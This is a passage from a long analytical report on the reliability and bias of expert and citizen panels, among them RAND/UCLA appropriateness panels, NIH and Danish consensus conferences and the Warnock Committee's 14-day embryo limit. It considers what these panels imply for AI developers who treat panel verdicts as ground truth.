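| Coronary revascularisation is necessary | 92–93% | 0.83 |
| Hysterectomy is inappropriate | 70–88% | 0.51 |

The heart panels agreed more often on inappropriate procedures than on necessary ones, but the kappa for inappropriate procedures was much lower. With 95% agreement, a kappa of 0.52 means that chance agreement was about 90%, which implies that the panels called only five or six scenarios in 100 inappropriate. At that rate, when one panel called a scenario inappropriate, another would have done the same only about 55% of the time.

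The hysterectomy panels had almost the same kappa for a different reason. Their verdicts were divided more evenly between the two options, so chance agreement was lower, but two of the three pairs of panels disagreed on more than a quarter of the scenarios.

Shekelle and colleagues next applied each panel's verdicts to people who had had the procedures. The proportion of cases classed as inappropriate varied by 100% between panels, so the highest figure was about twice the lowest. For example, a hospital's rate of inappropriate operations might be 5% by one panel's verdicts and 10% by another's, for the same patients. The proportion classed as necessary varied by 20%.

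Shekelle and colleagues concluded that the criteria may be useful for comparing groups of patients but should not by themselves direct an individual's care. A chatbot that answers health questions advises one person at a time, the use they warned against.

The experiment's design also made the panels more likely to agree. The same societies nominated all the experts, and the researchers kept the mix of doctors similar across panels. A company that recruited a second panel through its own contacts would probably see larger differences.

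Shekelle (2001), in *Sensitivity and specificity of the RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method to identify the overuse*, used the same panels to estimate how often a single panel is wrong. A panel would identify 68% of inappropriate heart procedures and wrongly label 1% of the others inappropriate. For hysterectomy, the figures were 89% and 14%. If 100 of 1,000 hysterectomies were truly inappropriate, the panel would label 215 inappropriate, 89 correctly and 126 wrongly. Earlier studies had therefore overestimated the overuse of hysterectomy and underestimated the overuse of heart procedures. But there was no independent list of correct answers, so these error rates come from a statistical model of how the panels' verdicts overlapped, and a mistake shared by all the panels would be counted as a correct verdict.

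### Replications for cataracts and in later reviews

Another group of researchers compared three panels on cataract surgery. One panel had only ophthalmologists. The other two mixed specialties, and one met while the other worked by mail. *Reproducibility of measures of overuse of cataract surgery by three physician panels* (1999) reports a weighted kappa of 0.53 across 2,894 scenarios, which gives partial credit for verdicts in neighbouring categories.

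| Panel | Scenarios rated inappropriate | Actual operations rated appropriate | Actual operations rated inappropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists only | 0.4% | 92% | 0.1% |
| Mixed, with a meeting | 6.6% | 92% | 1.9% |
| Mixed, by mail | 7.3% | 70% | 3.5% |

The two mixed panels judged surgery inappropriate in a similar share of the scenarios but reached very different conclusions about the 1,020 actual operations. Those operations fell into only 259 of the 2,894 scenarios, so a panel's views on a few common kinds of patient mattered far more than its views on the rest. The ophthalmologists and the mixed panel that met agreed about the operations partly because hardly any of those operations were clear cases of overuse. In a population with more overuse, their different standards would have led them to disagree more.

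Lawson, Gibbons and colleagues (2012), in *The appropriateness method has acceptable reliability and validity for assessing overuse*, reviewed 37 studies of the method and reported kappas between panels of 0.52 to 0.83 for bypass surgery and hysterectomy. This adds less support than it seems to, because the range and the procedures nearly match those of the 1998 experiment, and Shekelle co-wrote both papers. The test-retest figures are more informative, with kappas of 0.64 to 0.81 for joint replacement, bypass surgery and carotid endarterectomy, an operation that clears an artery in the neck to prevent strokes. Repeating the ratings did not reproduce every verdict, so some of the disagreement between panels is probably due to ordinary inconsistency rather than to who the members were.

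Fitch and colleagues suggest that separate panels agree most when they can extrapolate from solid evidence and when the outcomes are fairly objective. The evidence on heart procedures was much stronger than the evidence on hysterectomy. They present this explanation as a conjecture, since two procedures are too few to establish it. If it is right, panels' judgments are least repeatable where research is lacking or where patients' values matter most, and developers are most likely to use a panel in those cases.

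### How one or two seats can change the verdict

A panel's verdict can depend on very few of its members. Suppose nine experts rate a scenario 3, 4, 4, 5, 6, 7, 7, 8 and 8. The median is 6, so the verdict is "uncertain". If two experts who both rated it 8 had replaced those who gave the 3 and one of the 4s, the median would have been 7 and the verdict "appropriate", even with the other seven ratings unchanged.

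Replacing only the expert who gave the 3 would have been enough. The table also shows the result under the stricter rule in *Assessment of the appropriateness of the i-CONSENT guidelines recommendations*, a study of advice on informed consent whose panel included patient representatives. Under that rule, a panel of this size can call something appropriate only if at most two ratings fall outside the 7–9 range.

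| Members replaced by someone who gives an 8 | Ratings | Median | Usual rule | Stricter rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3, 4, 4, 5, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8 | 6 | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| The 3 | 4, 4, 5, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8 | 7 | Appropriate | Uncertain |
| The 3 and one 4 | 4, 5, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 7 | Appropriate | Uncertain |
| The 3 and both 4s | 5, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 8 | Appropriate | Appropriate |

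Real panels produce borderline results like these. In 1996, a Spanish panel on heart procedures met again to consider 90 of its roughly 2,000 verdicts that seemed inconsistent with the rest. Fitch and colleagues report that most of the 90 would have been classified differently if one or two panellists had shifted their ratings slightly. The panel unanimously changed some of the verdicts, nearly always towards approving the procedure.

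Random selection does not prevent this. Suppose 45% of all specialists would rate a scenario 7 or higher and the rest would rate it between 4 and 6. A randomly chosen panel of nine would call the procedure appropriate about 38% of the time, and two such panels would give different verdicts about 47% of the time. If 80% of specialists would rate it 7 or higher, two panels would differ only about 4% of the time. A second panel is therefore most useful for scenarios where the first was closely split, which a developer could identify from the first panel's ratings before paying for a second.

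### Do doctors favour their own procedures?

Bias in choosing panellists is more serious than chance, because it pushes many verdicts in the same direction. In the example above, if the organiser recruited from a group in which 65% rather than 45% favoured the procedure, the probability of an "appropriate" verdict would rise from 38% to 83%.

Research on medical panels consistently shows that ratings differ by panelists' specialty. Fitch and colleagues cite studies led by Leape in 1992 and Coulter in 1995 as evidence that panels from a single discipline generally approve more scenarios than mixed panels do. They also cite work by Kahan and others showing that, within mixed panels, members who perform the procedure give the highest average ratings, followed by doctors in related specialties and then primary care doctors.

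*Effect of panel composition on physician ratings of appropriateness* (Herrin, Etchason and colleagues, 1997) compared the ratings of surgeons and other doctors on a nine-member panel on surgery for abdominal aortic aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in the body's main artery. Across 782 scenarios, the three vascular surgeons rated the appropriateness of surgery 5.1 on average, and the other six doctors 4.5. On whether surgery was necessary, the averages were 6.8 and 5.8. The surgeons' ratings were also closer to the guidelines of their own professional societies. Herrin and colleagues warn that a panel's summary ratings can hide marked disagreement between groups of members. Under the usual rule, a panel would count as split only if three members rated very low and three very high, so a steady gap of half a point or a point would go unnoticed.

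*Effect of Specialty and Nationality on Panel Judgments of the Appropriateness* (Bernstein, Lazaro and colleagues, 2001) studied a panel of 13 heart surgeons and cardiologists who rated 842 scenarios. Each specialty rated the treatment it provides higher than the other specialty did. The surgeons, who perform bypass operations, rated bypass surgery 0.59 to 0.69 points higher than the cardiologists did, depending on the patient's condition. They rated angioplasty, which cardiologists perform, 0.64 to 1.22 points lower, so they did not simply favour intervention in general.

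Nationality mattered less among the panellists, who came from the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The Spanish members rated angioplasty significantly above the average for three of four heart conditions, but their ratings of bypass surgery were similar to everyone else's, and ratings from the other countries showed no particular pattern. A study of 13 people from five countries could easily have missed a real difference, and Bernstein and colleagues called it a pilot and wanted confirmation before multinational panels replaced national ones. The study also covered only two heart treatments, which doctors in all five countries learn about from much the same research, so it provides little evidence about whether nationality would matter on a question about a border dispute.

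Mixing specialties makes a panel broader, but someone still has to choose the proportions. An American panel on heart procedures had three surgeons, three cardiologists who perform invasive procedures, one cardiologist who does not, and two internists. The Spanish panel had four surgeons, four cardiologists of each kind, and no internists, because internists in Spain do not take part in these decisions. For a similar reason, a Dutch panel on enlarged prostates had only urologists. Each choice sensibly follows local practice, but leaving out generalists probably raises the panel's median rating, because they usually give lower ratings than specialists.

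The manual also advises organisers to look for acknowledged leaders without conflicts of interest, and says they should probably avoid people who are domineering or have rigid views on the subject. This makes for a better meeting, but it can also exclude a well-informed dissenter before the first rating, and neither the panel's agreement nor its median would show that anyone was missing.

### Bias or better knowledge

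Three explanations fit the gap in ratings between doctors who perform a procedure and those who don't. Doctors who perform it may rate it highly because they earn money from it or have built their careers on it. They may also know more. A surgeon has seen hundreds of patients recover from an operation that a family doctor knows mainly from referral letters, so the surgeon could be right and the family doctor too pessimistic. Or they may have thought highly of the procedure before they learned it, since doctors are more likely to learn an operation they believe in.

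A survey by Ayanian, Landrum and Normand (1998) helps to separate them. The researchers asked 1,058 internists, family practitioners and cardiologists in five American states when patients should have coronary angiography, an X-ray of the heart's arteries, after a heart attack. For uncomplicated cases, cardiologists who performed invasive procedures rated angiography higher than cardiologists who did not, so general knowledge of heart disease cannot explain the whole gap. Doctors at hospitals that offered angioplasty and bypass surgery also rated it higher for these cases. Doctors in New York and doctors employed by health maintenance organisations, which provide care for a fixed payment, rated it lower.

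Local habits seem a likelier explanation than medical knowledge for why New York doctors were more sceptical than doctors in Texas. Those in health maintenance organisations may also have been influenced by their employers, which save money when doctors order fewer procedures. The low ratings are therefore not necessarily unbiased. An organiser who replaced every specialist with a doctor who had nothing to gain from the procedure might bring in doctors who benefit from avoiding it.

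Ayanian and colleagues also compared the survey with a panel of nine experts. The two groups' median ratings were within one point of each other for 17 of 20 kinds of patient, which suggests that a well-designed panel can represent its profession closely. But one point can separate "uncertain" from "appropriate". The experts gave lower ratings when the patient was older, while the doctors in the survey did not. The comparison cannot show which group was right about older patients.

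### Checking the verdicts against what happened to patients

Later trials can sometimes show whether a panel was right. When a RAND panel rated carotid endarterectomy in 1984, only one randomised trial of the operation had been done, and six more followed over the next 14 years. Shekelle, Chassin and Park (1998), in *Assessing the Predictive Validity of the RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method Criteria*, found that the trials confirmed the panel's ratings for 44 scenarios and refuted none. Goldman thinks this kind of track record may be the best evidence of expertise. But those 44 scenarios covered almost 30% of the operations performed in 1981, so the panel's record on the rest remains unknown.

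Two panels can also disagree about many patients and still both be informative. In *Appropriateness criteria for coronary angiography in angina* (Hemingway, Chen and colleagues, 2008), two independent British panels rated 2,400 scenarios, and their agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.58. The researchers then followed 9,356 patients with recent chest pain for a median of three years. Among patients the first panel's ratings marked as suitable for angiography, those who did not have it died of heart disease or had heart attacks and related events at 2.8 times the rate of those who did, after adjustment for age and several other factors. With the second panel's ratings, the figure was 2.5 times.

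The higher rates do not prove that missing the examination caused the harm, because doctors may have chosen not to examine patients who were frailer in ways the records did not show. But the two figures were similar, which suggests that both panels had identified a group for whom the decision mattered. The panels differed much more on the share of suitable patients who had missed the examination, which was 57% by the first panel's standard and 71% by the second's. A health service that had convened only one panel could not have known how much its figure depended on which panel it used.

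Outcomes could also help settle whether specialists' higher ratings reflect bias or knowledge. Researchers could take the scenarios on which surgeons and generalists disagreed, find those that a trial later resolved, and count how often each group had been closer to the trial's result.

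## Consensus conferences: experts as judges or as witnesses

Doctors who perform a procedure tend to rate it more highly than other doctors do. One remedy is to let the specialists argue their case but have other people decide. Two public institutions did this and called it a consensus conference. At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, the judges were mostly health professionals and scientists with no stake in the question. The Danish Board of Technology, which the Danish Parliament set up to encourage debate about new technologies, used ordinary citizens as judges.

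### A jury with no stake in the question

NIH started its programme in 1977 to tell doctors and the public what the evidence showed about disputed tests and treatments. Baratz's *Background Paper for the Committee to Improve the NIH Consensus Development Program* describes how it worked in the 1980s. A planning committee of NIH staff, outside researchers and the panel's future chair drafted the questions, usually four to six, and proposed the speakers and panellists. NIH's guidelines required topics that technical evidence could clarify, so that the outcome would not depend mainly on the panellists' value judgements.

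NIH's *About the Consensus Development Program* gives the later rules. A panel had 12 to 16 unpaid members, including doctors, statisticians, people from fields such as law or ethics, and representatives of the public. NIH excluded anyone with a financial or research interest in the topic, and anyone who had published on it or taken a public position. It had tried "balanced" panels, with equal numbers of advocates on each side, but their discussions tended to become unproductive arguments. Forum AI recruits prominent figures from both parties, so it more closely resembles the balanced panels that NIH gave up.

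The leading specialists appeared as witnesses. A typical conference had about 21 speakers, three of whom presented a systematic review of the research. The other 18 were experts on the topic, often with strong opinions. The judges at NIH were also experts, but usually not the leading ones on the question they were deciding.

The public could attend the hearings and question the speakers. After a day and a half of testimony, the panel withdrew to finish its draft, sometimes working into the early hours. It presented the draft the next morning, listened to the audience's comments, made any changes and met the press the same day.

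Critics thought the conferences moved too fast. In 1984, a panel on cholesterol advised all Americans over two to eat less fat. It relied partly on a trial of a cholesterol-lowering drug in high-risk men, which reduced heart attacks and deaths from heart disease by 19% but did not significantly reduce deaths overall. Baratz cites one critic who called the advice an unjustifiable extrapolation, and another who blamed the shortage of time and the panel's bias against cholesterol. Panelists can be biased even when people with published opinions are excluded.

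The planning committee also had a good deal of power, because it chose the questions. Only five of 84 questions from conferences in the early 1980s concerned economics, law or ethics. A 1983 conference on liver transplants kept to technical matters, although insurers were unlikely to pay for the operation if the panel called it experimental. Two researchers whom Baratz cites argued that such considerations influenced the panel's statement without anyone admitting it. The planners of another conference, on the dangerous childhood illness Reye's syndrome, left out the question of whether aspirin was linked to it. The audience and some panellists objected at the public hearing, and the panel added a short section on aspirin.

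### The 1994 ulcer conference

Doctors once thought stress and diet caused peptic ulcers, which are sores in the stomach or the first part of the intestine. Later they blamed stomach acid. Ulcers healed with drugs that reduce acid but often came back. In 1982, Robin Warren and Barry Marshall isolated a bacterium, later named *Helicobacter pylori*, from the stomach lining and found it in most people with ulcers.

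NIH held a conference on the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* in February 1994. The panel's statement, *Helicobacter Pylori in Peptic Ulcer Disease* (1994), recommends treating every infected ulcer patient with both antimicrobial and acid-reducing drugs, whether the ulcer is the first or a recurrence. It advises against routinely testing or treating people without ulcers.

The evidence for treating the infection in ulcer patients was already strong. The best-studied combination of drugs eliminated it in about 90% of cases, and once it was gone, fewer than 10% of patients had another ulcer within a year. The panel was more cautious about how the bacterium caused ulcers, because most infected people never develop one and researchers had no animal model of the disease, but it could recommend treatment without settling that question.

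The panel mostly followed the specialists. BioWorld reported that week that the data behind the panel's conclusions had "long been available". Fendrick, Hirth and Chernew (1996), in *Differences between generalist and specialist physicians regarding Helicobacter pylori*, surveyed American doctors shortly after the conference. By April 1994, 99% of the gastroenterologists who replied had adopted the treatment, while about a third of the primary care doctors had never prescribed it. The response rate was only 30%, and doctors interested in the bacterium were probably more likely to reply. Still, two months is a short time for a specialty to change its practice, so most gastroenterologists had probably changed before the panel met, and the statement was news mainly to generalists.

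NIH's rules barred Marshall from the panel because he had publicly championed the bacterial explanation for years. This excluded one of the people most likely to be right, but the panel still reached the right answer on ulcers because it had access to his evidence, which other researchers had confirmed. A neutral panel might have done worse in 1984, when Marshall's view had few supporters and much less evidence behind it.

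The rule also protected the verdict from commercial interests. *Transitioning of Helicobacter pylori Therapy from Trial and Error to Antimicrobial Stewardship* reports that the drug company AstraZeneca sponsored a series of other consensus conferences on the bacterium to promote omeprazole, its acid-reducing drug.

In February 1994, an NIH consensus panel declined to recommend treating Helicobacter pylori infection to prevent stomach cancer, because nobody had adequately studied whether that would work. Four months later, the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified the bacterium as a cause of cancer in humans, and later trials found that eliminating it reduces the risk. The panel's caution was reasonable at the time, but a developer who used its statement as ground truth today would mark a correct answer wrong. NIH calls its consensus statements snapshots in time, and its archived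 copy of this one warns that some of the material may be "at worst simply wrong".

### Whether doctors followed the advice

If specialists had already changed their practice, the conference's main value would have been to persuade everyone else. In *Influence of the NIH Consensus Conference on Helicobacter Pylori on Physician Prescribing*, Thamer, Ray and colleagues (1998) looked for this effect in 12,737 outpatient visits for ulcers in Pennsylvania by patients on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. The prescribing rate for antimicrobial drugs rose from 6.5% in January 1993 to 10.2% in February 1996, but the researchers could not attribute the increase to the conference. These figures understate how many patients received the treatment at some point, because a course lasts two weeks while many patients take acid-reducing drugs for years. Over the same period,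 the rate for omeprazole rose from 9.4% to 25.6%, so doctors were not simply slow to change.

Earlier conferences had done little better. RAND researchers checked hospital records against the advice of four NIH panels. Sox, in *Effectiveness Research and Changing Physician Practice Patterns*, reports these results, which show the percentage of cases in which doctors followed the advice:

| Recommendation | Year starting 24 months before the conference | Year starting 12 months before | Year starting 9 months after |
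|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the breast and nearby lymph nodes in early breast cancer | 74% | 79% | 84% |
| Test breast tumours for oestrogen receptors | 54% | 78% | 86% |
| Let low-risk women attempt labour after a caesarean | 6% | 11% | 29% |
| X-ray the heart's arteries on first admission for unstable angina | 14% | 29% | 24% |

Sox thinks the conference affected only receptor testing, where compliance was significantly higher afterwards than in the two earlier years combined. Even that effect is doubtful, because the existing trend could explain the difference. Testing rose by 24 percentage points in the year before the conference and by only eight in the 21 months after it. However, testing could not have kept rising at the earlier rate, because it was already close to 80%.

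These studies measure influence, not accuracy. Doctors may fail to follow good advice because they never heard of it or because their habits are hard to change. They may also ignore bad advice. But a model trained to follow a panel's statement applies the advice, good or bad, in every relevant conversation from the day of its release.

NIH ended the programme in 2013, after more than 160 statements. The NIH Office of Disease Prevention's *Consensus Development Program* explains that few organisations reviewed medical evidence in 1977, but that by 2013 several were doing it well, including the Cochrane Collaboration, an international research network, and the US Preventive Services Task Force. It does not mention the evidence that the statements had little effect in practice.

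### Citizens as judges in Denmark

The Danish Board of Technology held its first consensus conference in 1987. Hendriks (2005) explains in *Lay Citizen Deliberations* that the Danes radically changed the NIH model by putting lay citizens in charge of the deliberations. Unlike NIH, which tried to avoid questions that depended on values, the Board preferred current, controversial topics that required expert knowledge but also raised unresolved questions about attitudes and regulation.

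The organisers invited citizens at random and chose a panel, typically of about 15, mixed in age, sex, occupation and other characteristics. Over two weekends, the citizens studied the topic, wrote the questions for the conference and chose their witnesses from a list of experts and interest groups. The conference lasted four days. The witnesses answered the questions in public for two days, while the citizens met privately periodically to work out what they had not understood and what to ask next. The citizens then wrote the report themselves and presented it to an audience that included decision-makers. In some conferences, the witnesses could respond to the report, and the citizens could revise it.

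The reports had no legal force, and their influence varied. After the 1987 conference on gene technology in industry and agriculture, Parliament decided not to fund work on animals under a gene technology research programme. Some other conferences led to new or amended laws, and some had little or no effect. Hendriks found little evidence that conferences outside Denmark directly influenced policy. Few of their organisers had the Board's close links to a parliament. Despite those links, the Danish government dissolved the Board in 2011, according to Participedia, and a private foundation took over its work.

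### Putting economists on trial

A conference in May 2003 examined environmental economics, which puts a price on things such as clean water or a longer life so that a government can compare a policy's benefits with its costs. The subject was politically sensitive. Denmark's centre-right government had promised "more environment for money" and had set up an institute to carry out such analyses. The institute's head, Bjørn Lomborg, was a statistician well known for disputing environmentalists' warnings. Blok attended the conference and studied its documents for *Experts on public trial* (2007).

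The 19 witnesses included nine economists. One dispute among them was over the discount rate, which sets how much less a future benefit counts than a present one. At a rate of 3% a year, preventing a million kroner of damage 50 years from now is worth about 228,000 kroner today. At 6%, it is worth about 54,000, and at zero, the full million. Economists can measure how people trade present money for future money, but how much a government should care about people born in 2050 is partly a moral question.

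The citizens accepted environmental economics as "a useful practical tool", with conditions. They said that economists should always state the uncertainties publicly and work with other disciplines, such as medicine and sociology, and that politicians should set the goals of environmental policy and not leave ethical questions to economists. The citizens also noted that the economists seemed to disagree about the discount rate. They criticised surveys that ask how much people would pay for a cleaner environment, because these treat people more as consumers than as citizens.

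Parliament's environmental policy group did not discuss the report. The Board's project coordinator told Blok that this lack of interest was unusual and disappointing. Blok argues that the government had already committed itself to environmental economics, so a qualified verdict came too late to matter.

### Whether lay panels understand, and who can steer them

Hardwig argued that a layperson cannot tell whether an objection to an expert's view is any good, which would make citizens poor judges of technical testimony. The evidence from consensus conferences is somewhat more encouraging. Hendriks reports that citizens took the work seriously, learned about the issues and often changed their minds. But people can learn a lot and still judge poorly, and few studies have compared conferences. In the early 1980s, a team of scientists, administrators and interest groups evaluated a German project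 in which citizens assessed national energy plans. The team thought the method worked when citizens had direct experience of the issue, but disagreed about whether it worked for regional and national questions.

The 2003 conference is a better test of understanding because the subject was so technical. The citizens recognised that the discount rate was disputed and that the estimates were very uncertain, points that specialists also raise. They could do so because they heard the witnesses argue with one another. A layperson who cannot find the flaw in an economist's method may still understand it when another expert points it out.

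This makes the choice of witnesses very important. One witness, an environmental sociologist, proposed a discount rate of zero, which led the economists to disagree openly about the right figure. Parts of her testimony about ethics and about consumers and citizens reappeared almost word for word in the citizens' report. Blok also thinks that a well-spoken natural scientist persuaded the panel to stress the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should act against serious risks before the evidence is certain. He inferred these influences from the final text because he could not observe the private discussions. The citizens may have repeated the sociologist's arguments because they were the best ones they heard, or because they were impressed by a good performance, which Goldman considers a weak sign of expertise.

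The organisers influenced the result too. The citizens chose from a list prepared by a committee of experts, and the panel heard no ecological economists, who question some of the discipline's basic assumptions. The background booklet began from the premise that environmental economics would become more influential, which made rejecting the method altogether seem unrealistic. *The Danish consensus conference model in Switzerland and France*, which compares two conferences held in 1998, likewise concludes that the organisers' initial framing of the issue strongly affects how democratic such an event is.

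NIH panels were open to the same influence, since a planning committee chose their speakers and questions. But they relied less than lay panels do on witnesses to expose one another's mistakes, because they included statisticians, who could spot a badly designed trial themselves. In later years they also received a systematic review about six weeks before the conference.

Organisers could measure the effect of witnesses by giving two lay panels the same question but different speakers. German planning cells, which are similar panels of about 25 citizens, come close to this because several cells consider the same question. In 2001 and 2002, 18 cells with 425 citizens in all considered consumer protection in Bavaria. But every cell in a project follows an identical programme, so comparing their conclusions could show the effect of changing the citizens but not of changing the speakers.

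### Dividing the question between experts and citizens

A lay panel has little standing to judge whether a drug works. Its standing is strongest on questions that the facts cannot settle without a choice between values. In 1992, for example, a Danish panel rejected genetically engineering new pets but accepted it for developing a cancer treatment. Biologists could tell the panel what was possible and how it would affect the animals, but their expertise could not determine which purposes justified genetic engineering.

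Random selection does not by itself give 15 people the right to decide for everyone else. A view that one citizen in ten holds would be missing from about 21% of randomly chosen panels of that size. Voters also cannot remove a panel whose verdict they dislike. The Danish model partly avoided this problem because the citizens only advised elected politicians, who remained responsible for the decision.

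It is also hard to separate facts from values in advance. The NIH's liver transplant panel officially discussed only medicine but influenced a decision about insurance, and the Danish citizens had to understand a technical method before they could identify its moral assumptions. Experts who testify in public, unlike a panel that delivers only a verdict, can at least be asked which of their conclusions rest on evidence and which on preference.

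### Lay deliberation about AI behaviour

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, used public input to train a language model in 2023. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues describe the experiment in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024). Anthropic trains its models partly with a "constitution", a list of written principles against which a model compares possible answers. The researchers asked about 1,000 American adults, broadly representative of the population, what the principles should be. On a website, participants cast 38,252 votes on one another's statements and could add their own, contributing 1,127 in total.

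The researchers turned the statements with broad support into a constitution, about half of which overlapped with Anthropic's own. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on making the model accessible to people with disabilities. A model trained on it did about as well as one trained on Anthropic's on language and math tests, and showed less social bias on a standard test.

The experiment shows that a developer can turn public views into a working model without making it less capable. It is weaker evidence about deliberation, because the participants heard no witnesses and did not discuss the statements with one another. Each person voted on only about 34 statements on average. The researchers also selected statements that had support across groups of voters, so the constitution left out many of the issues that divided the public, which are the ones where a developer most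 needs a fair procedure.

A forum that Meta held with Stanford University in October 2023 was closer to the Danish procedure. In it, 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how chatbots should behave. They read background material, talked in small online groups and asked experts questions. Most were willing to accept human-like chatbots as long as users knew they were dealing with AI. The participants gave their views by answering the organisers' survey questions before and after the discussions, whereas the Danish citizens wrote both the questions and the verdict.

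## The Warnock Committee: whether moral questions have experts

Denmark asked panels of citizens to judge moral questions about technology, but Britain gave the question of how to treat human embryos to an appointed committee. In 1978, Louise Brown became the first child born through in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body. IVF left some embryos that no woman would carry, and no British law governed what scientists could do with them. In July 1982, the government set up an inquiry under the philosopher Mary Warnock. Two years later, the committee proposed that nobody should keep a human embryo alive in a laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation. Parliament made this limit law in 1990, and many other countries adopted it.

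The committee's members agreed on most of the biology but disagreed about how people should treat an embryo, and it is not obvious that anyone is an expert on that.

### How the committee chose 14 days

Warnock was the only professional philosopher among the 16 members. The others included six doctors, a biologist who studied mammalian development, three members of the legal profession, two social workers and a professor of theology. The committee received evidence from about 300 organisations and individuals, as well as 695 letters and submissions from the public. *A 14-day limit for bioethics* (Cavaliere, 2017) points out that the committee never published this evidence or explained how it had influenced the recommendations.

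In the Department of Health & Social Security's *Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology* (1984), the committee's members say they were reluctant to dictate morals to the public. They thought their own feelings would not justify a law, even if they all felt the same, so they tried to argue for their positions while accepting that "matters of ultimate value are not susceptible of proof". They declined to say when a person's life begins, because they thought any answer would mix facts with moral judgements. Instead, they asked how it is right to treat an embryo.

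The groups that gave evidence proposed very different limits for research:

| Proposed limit | Days after fertilisation | Supporters |
|---|---|---|
| The embryo starts to implant in the womb | About 6 | Some groups |
| Implantation ends | 11–13 | Medical Research Council, Royal College of Physicians |
| A fixed number of days | 14 | British Medical Association |
| Early neural development begins | 17 | Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists |
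| The neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord, begins to close | 22–23, less a few days for safety | Some who thought that only the embryo's ability to feel pain mattered |

The committee thought it could not choose between these on biological grounds, because an embryo develops continuously and no stage matters more than the others. But the members wanted a precise limit to calm public anxiety, and they based it on the primitive streak, a line of cells that appears about 15 days after fertilisation. An embryo can form identical twins until then, so they treated the streak as the start of an individual's development and set the limit just before it, at 14 days. Warnock later added a practical reason, quoted in BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026): "everyone can count up to 14". A US government report had already proposed the same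 limit in 1979.

An embryologist can say when the primitive streak appears, and a regulator knows which rules inspectors can enforce. Neither kind of knowledge shows that an embryo deserves more protection once it can no longer become twins.

### Three dissents and a free vote

Half of the 16 members signed at least one formal dissent. Two would have let licensed, non-profit agencies arrange surrogate pregnancies. Three others opposed all experiments on embryos. They argued that an embryo, unlike an egg or a sperm, will develop into a person in the right surroundings, so it is wrong to create one and then deliberately destroy it. They also predicted that pressure from researchers would erode the 14-day limit.

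Four members accepted research on embryos left over from fertility treatment but opposed creating embryos for research. The three who opposed all embryo research also opposed creating embryos for it, so the committee approved the practice by only nine to seven. If the government had chosen 16 members at random from a large pool of candidates, nine-sixteenths of whom shared the majority's view, the committee would still have lacked a majority for that view about 40% of the time.

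The six doctors disagreed about embryo research despite their medical training. Four supported the majority, one opposed creating embryos for research, and one opposed all embryo research. Readers know this because the dissenters signed their names and gave their reasons, which NewsBench's graders do not do.

Parliament debated embryo research on 23 April 1990, and the government let its members vote as they wished. According to UK Parliament records, the House of Commons voted 364 to 193 against a ban and then 362 to 189 for the clause that allowed licensed research. One MP asked to hear the professional opinion of the government's chief medical officer. The health secretary, Kenneth Clarke, replied that the officer was an adviser with no policy of his own on such matters. Clarke summarised the scientific arguments but told MPs that the issue was essentially ethical and that each of them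 had to judge it.

A supporter of research told the House that the Royal Society had canvassed its 2,000 fellows and only three had expressed doubts. Yet 35% of the MPs who voted wanted a ban. The scientists' agreement was good evidence that the research would be useful, but it was no argument against the view of some MPs that no benefit could justify destroying an embryo.

### The limit in 2026

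British law still sets the limit at 14 days, or at the appearance of the primitive streak if that comes sooner. For decades the rule barely restricted scientists, because they could not keep embryos alive that long. In 2016, two teams kept embryos alive almost to the limit. In 2024, Britain's fertility regulator recommended extending it to 28 days (BioNews, *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*). On 8 December 2026, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent body, recommended a maximum of 30 days after an expert working group's review and a public dialogue. It argued that the research could improve IVF and reduce miscarriages. A 30-day limit would be later than every point in the table above, including the one that some utilitarians had proposed in 1984.

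The three members who opposed all research were therefore right about the pressure to extend the limit. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*, the ethicist Anna Smajdor asks whether the rule was ever a moral constraint or only a signal to the public that some things were off limits. She adds that the public hears about the benefits of longer research from scientists, who have the most to gain from it. Norah Fogarty, a scientist quoted in the same collection, supports the extension and calls it an ethical question for society, not a scientific one.

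The 14-day limit is more accurately seen as a compromise that people with different moral views could accept than as a moral discovery. If the committee had discovered that embryos acquire a new moral status on day 15, better laboratory techniques would be no reason to move the limit. A compromise can be sensible and legitimate, but a developer who used it as ground truth would teach a model that a political settlement was a moral fact.

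### Do philosophers know better?

In "Moral Experts" (1972), the philosopher Peter Singer argued against a common view of the time, that philosophers have no special insight into right and wrong. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* (Schuster and Kilov, 2025) quotes his main claim, that someone familiar with moral concepts and arguments, with plenty of time to gather information and think, should reach "a soundly based conclusion more often" than someone with neither advantage.

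The best reply to Singer's argument is that good reasoning from a false premise can still lead to a false conclusion. Two philosophers can argue flawlessly from different views of the embryo and reach opposite conclusions. As Schuster and Kilov observe, philosophers disagree about particular cases, general principles and the nature of morality itself. When David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed philosophers in 2020, about half accepted eating meat in ordinary circumstances, while nearly half favoured vegetarianism or veganism. If that question has one correct answer, a randomly chosen philosopher has only about an even chance of giving it. Singer could still be right that philosophers do better than other people on average. His argument is most convincing for tasks such as spotting inconsistencies and bad inferences, which philosophers could usefully do when reviewing a model's answers.

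Sarah McGrath raised a different problem, that nobody can independently check who is reliable about morality. A doubter can compare a weather forecaster's predictions with the weather, and two dermatologists who disagree about a mole can order a biopsy. But the only way to check an ethicist's verdict on embryo research is to make a moral judgement about embryo research, which is what the person seeking an expert hoped to avoid. On McGrath's argument, some people may still judge better than others, but they are hard to identify because they cannot have the kind of track record that Goldman thought might be a novice's best evidence.

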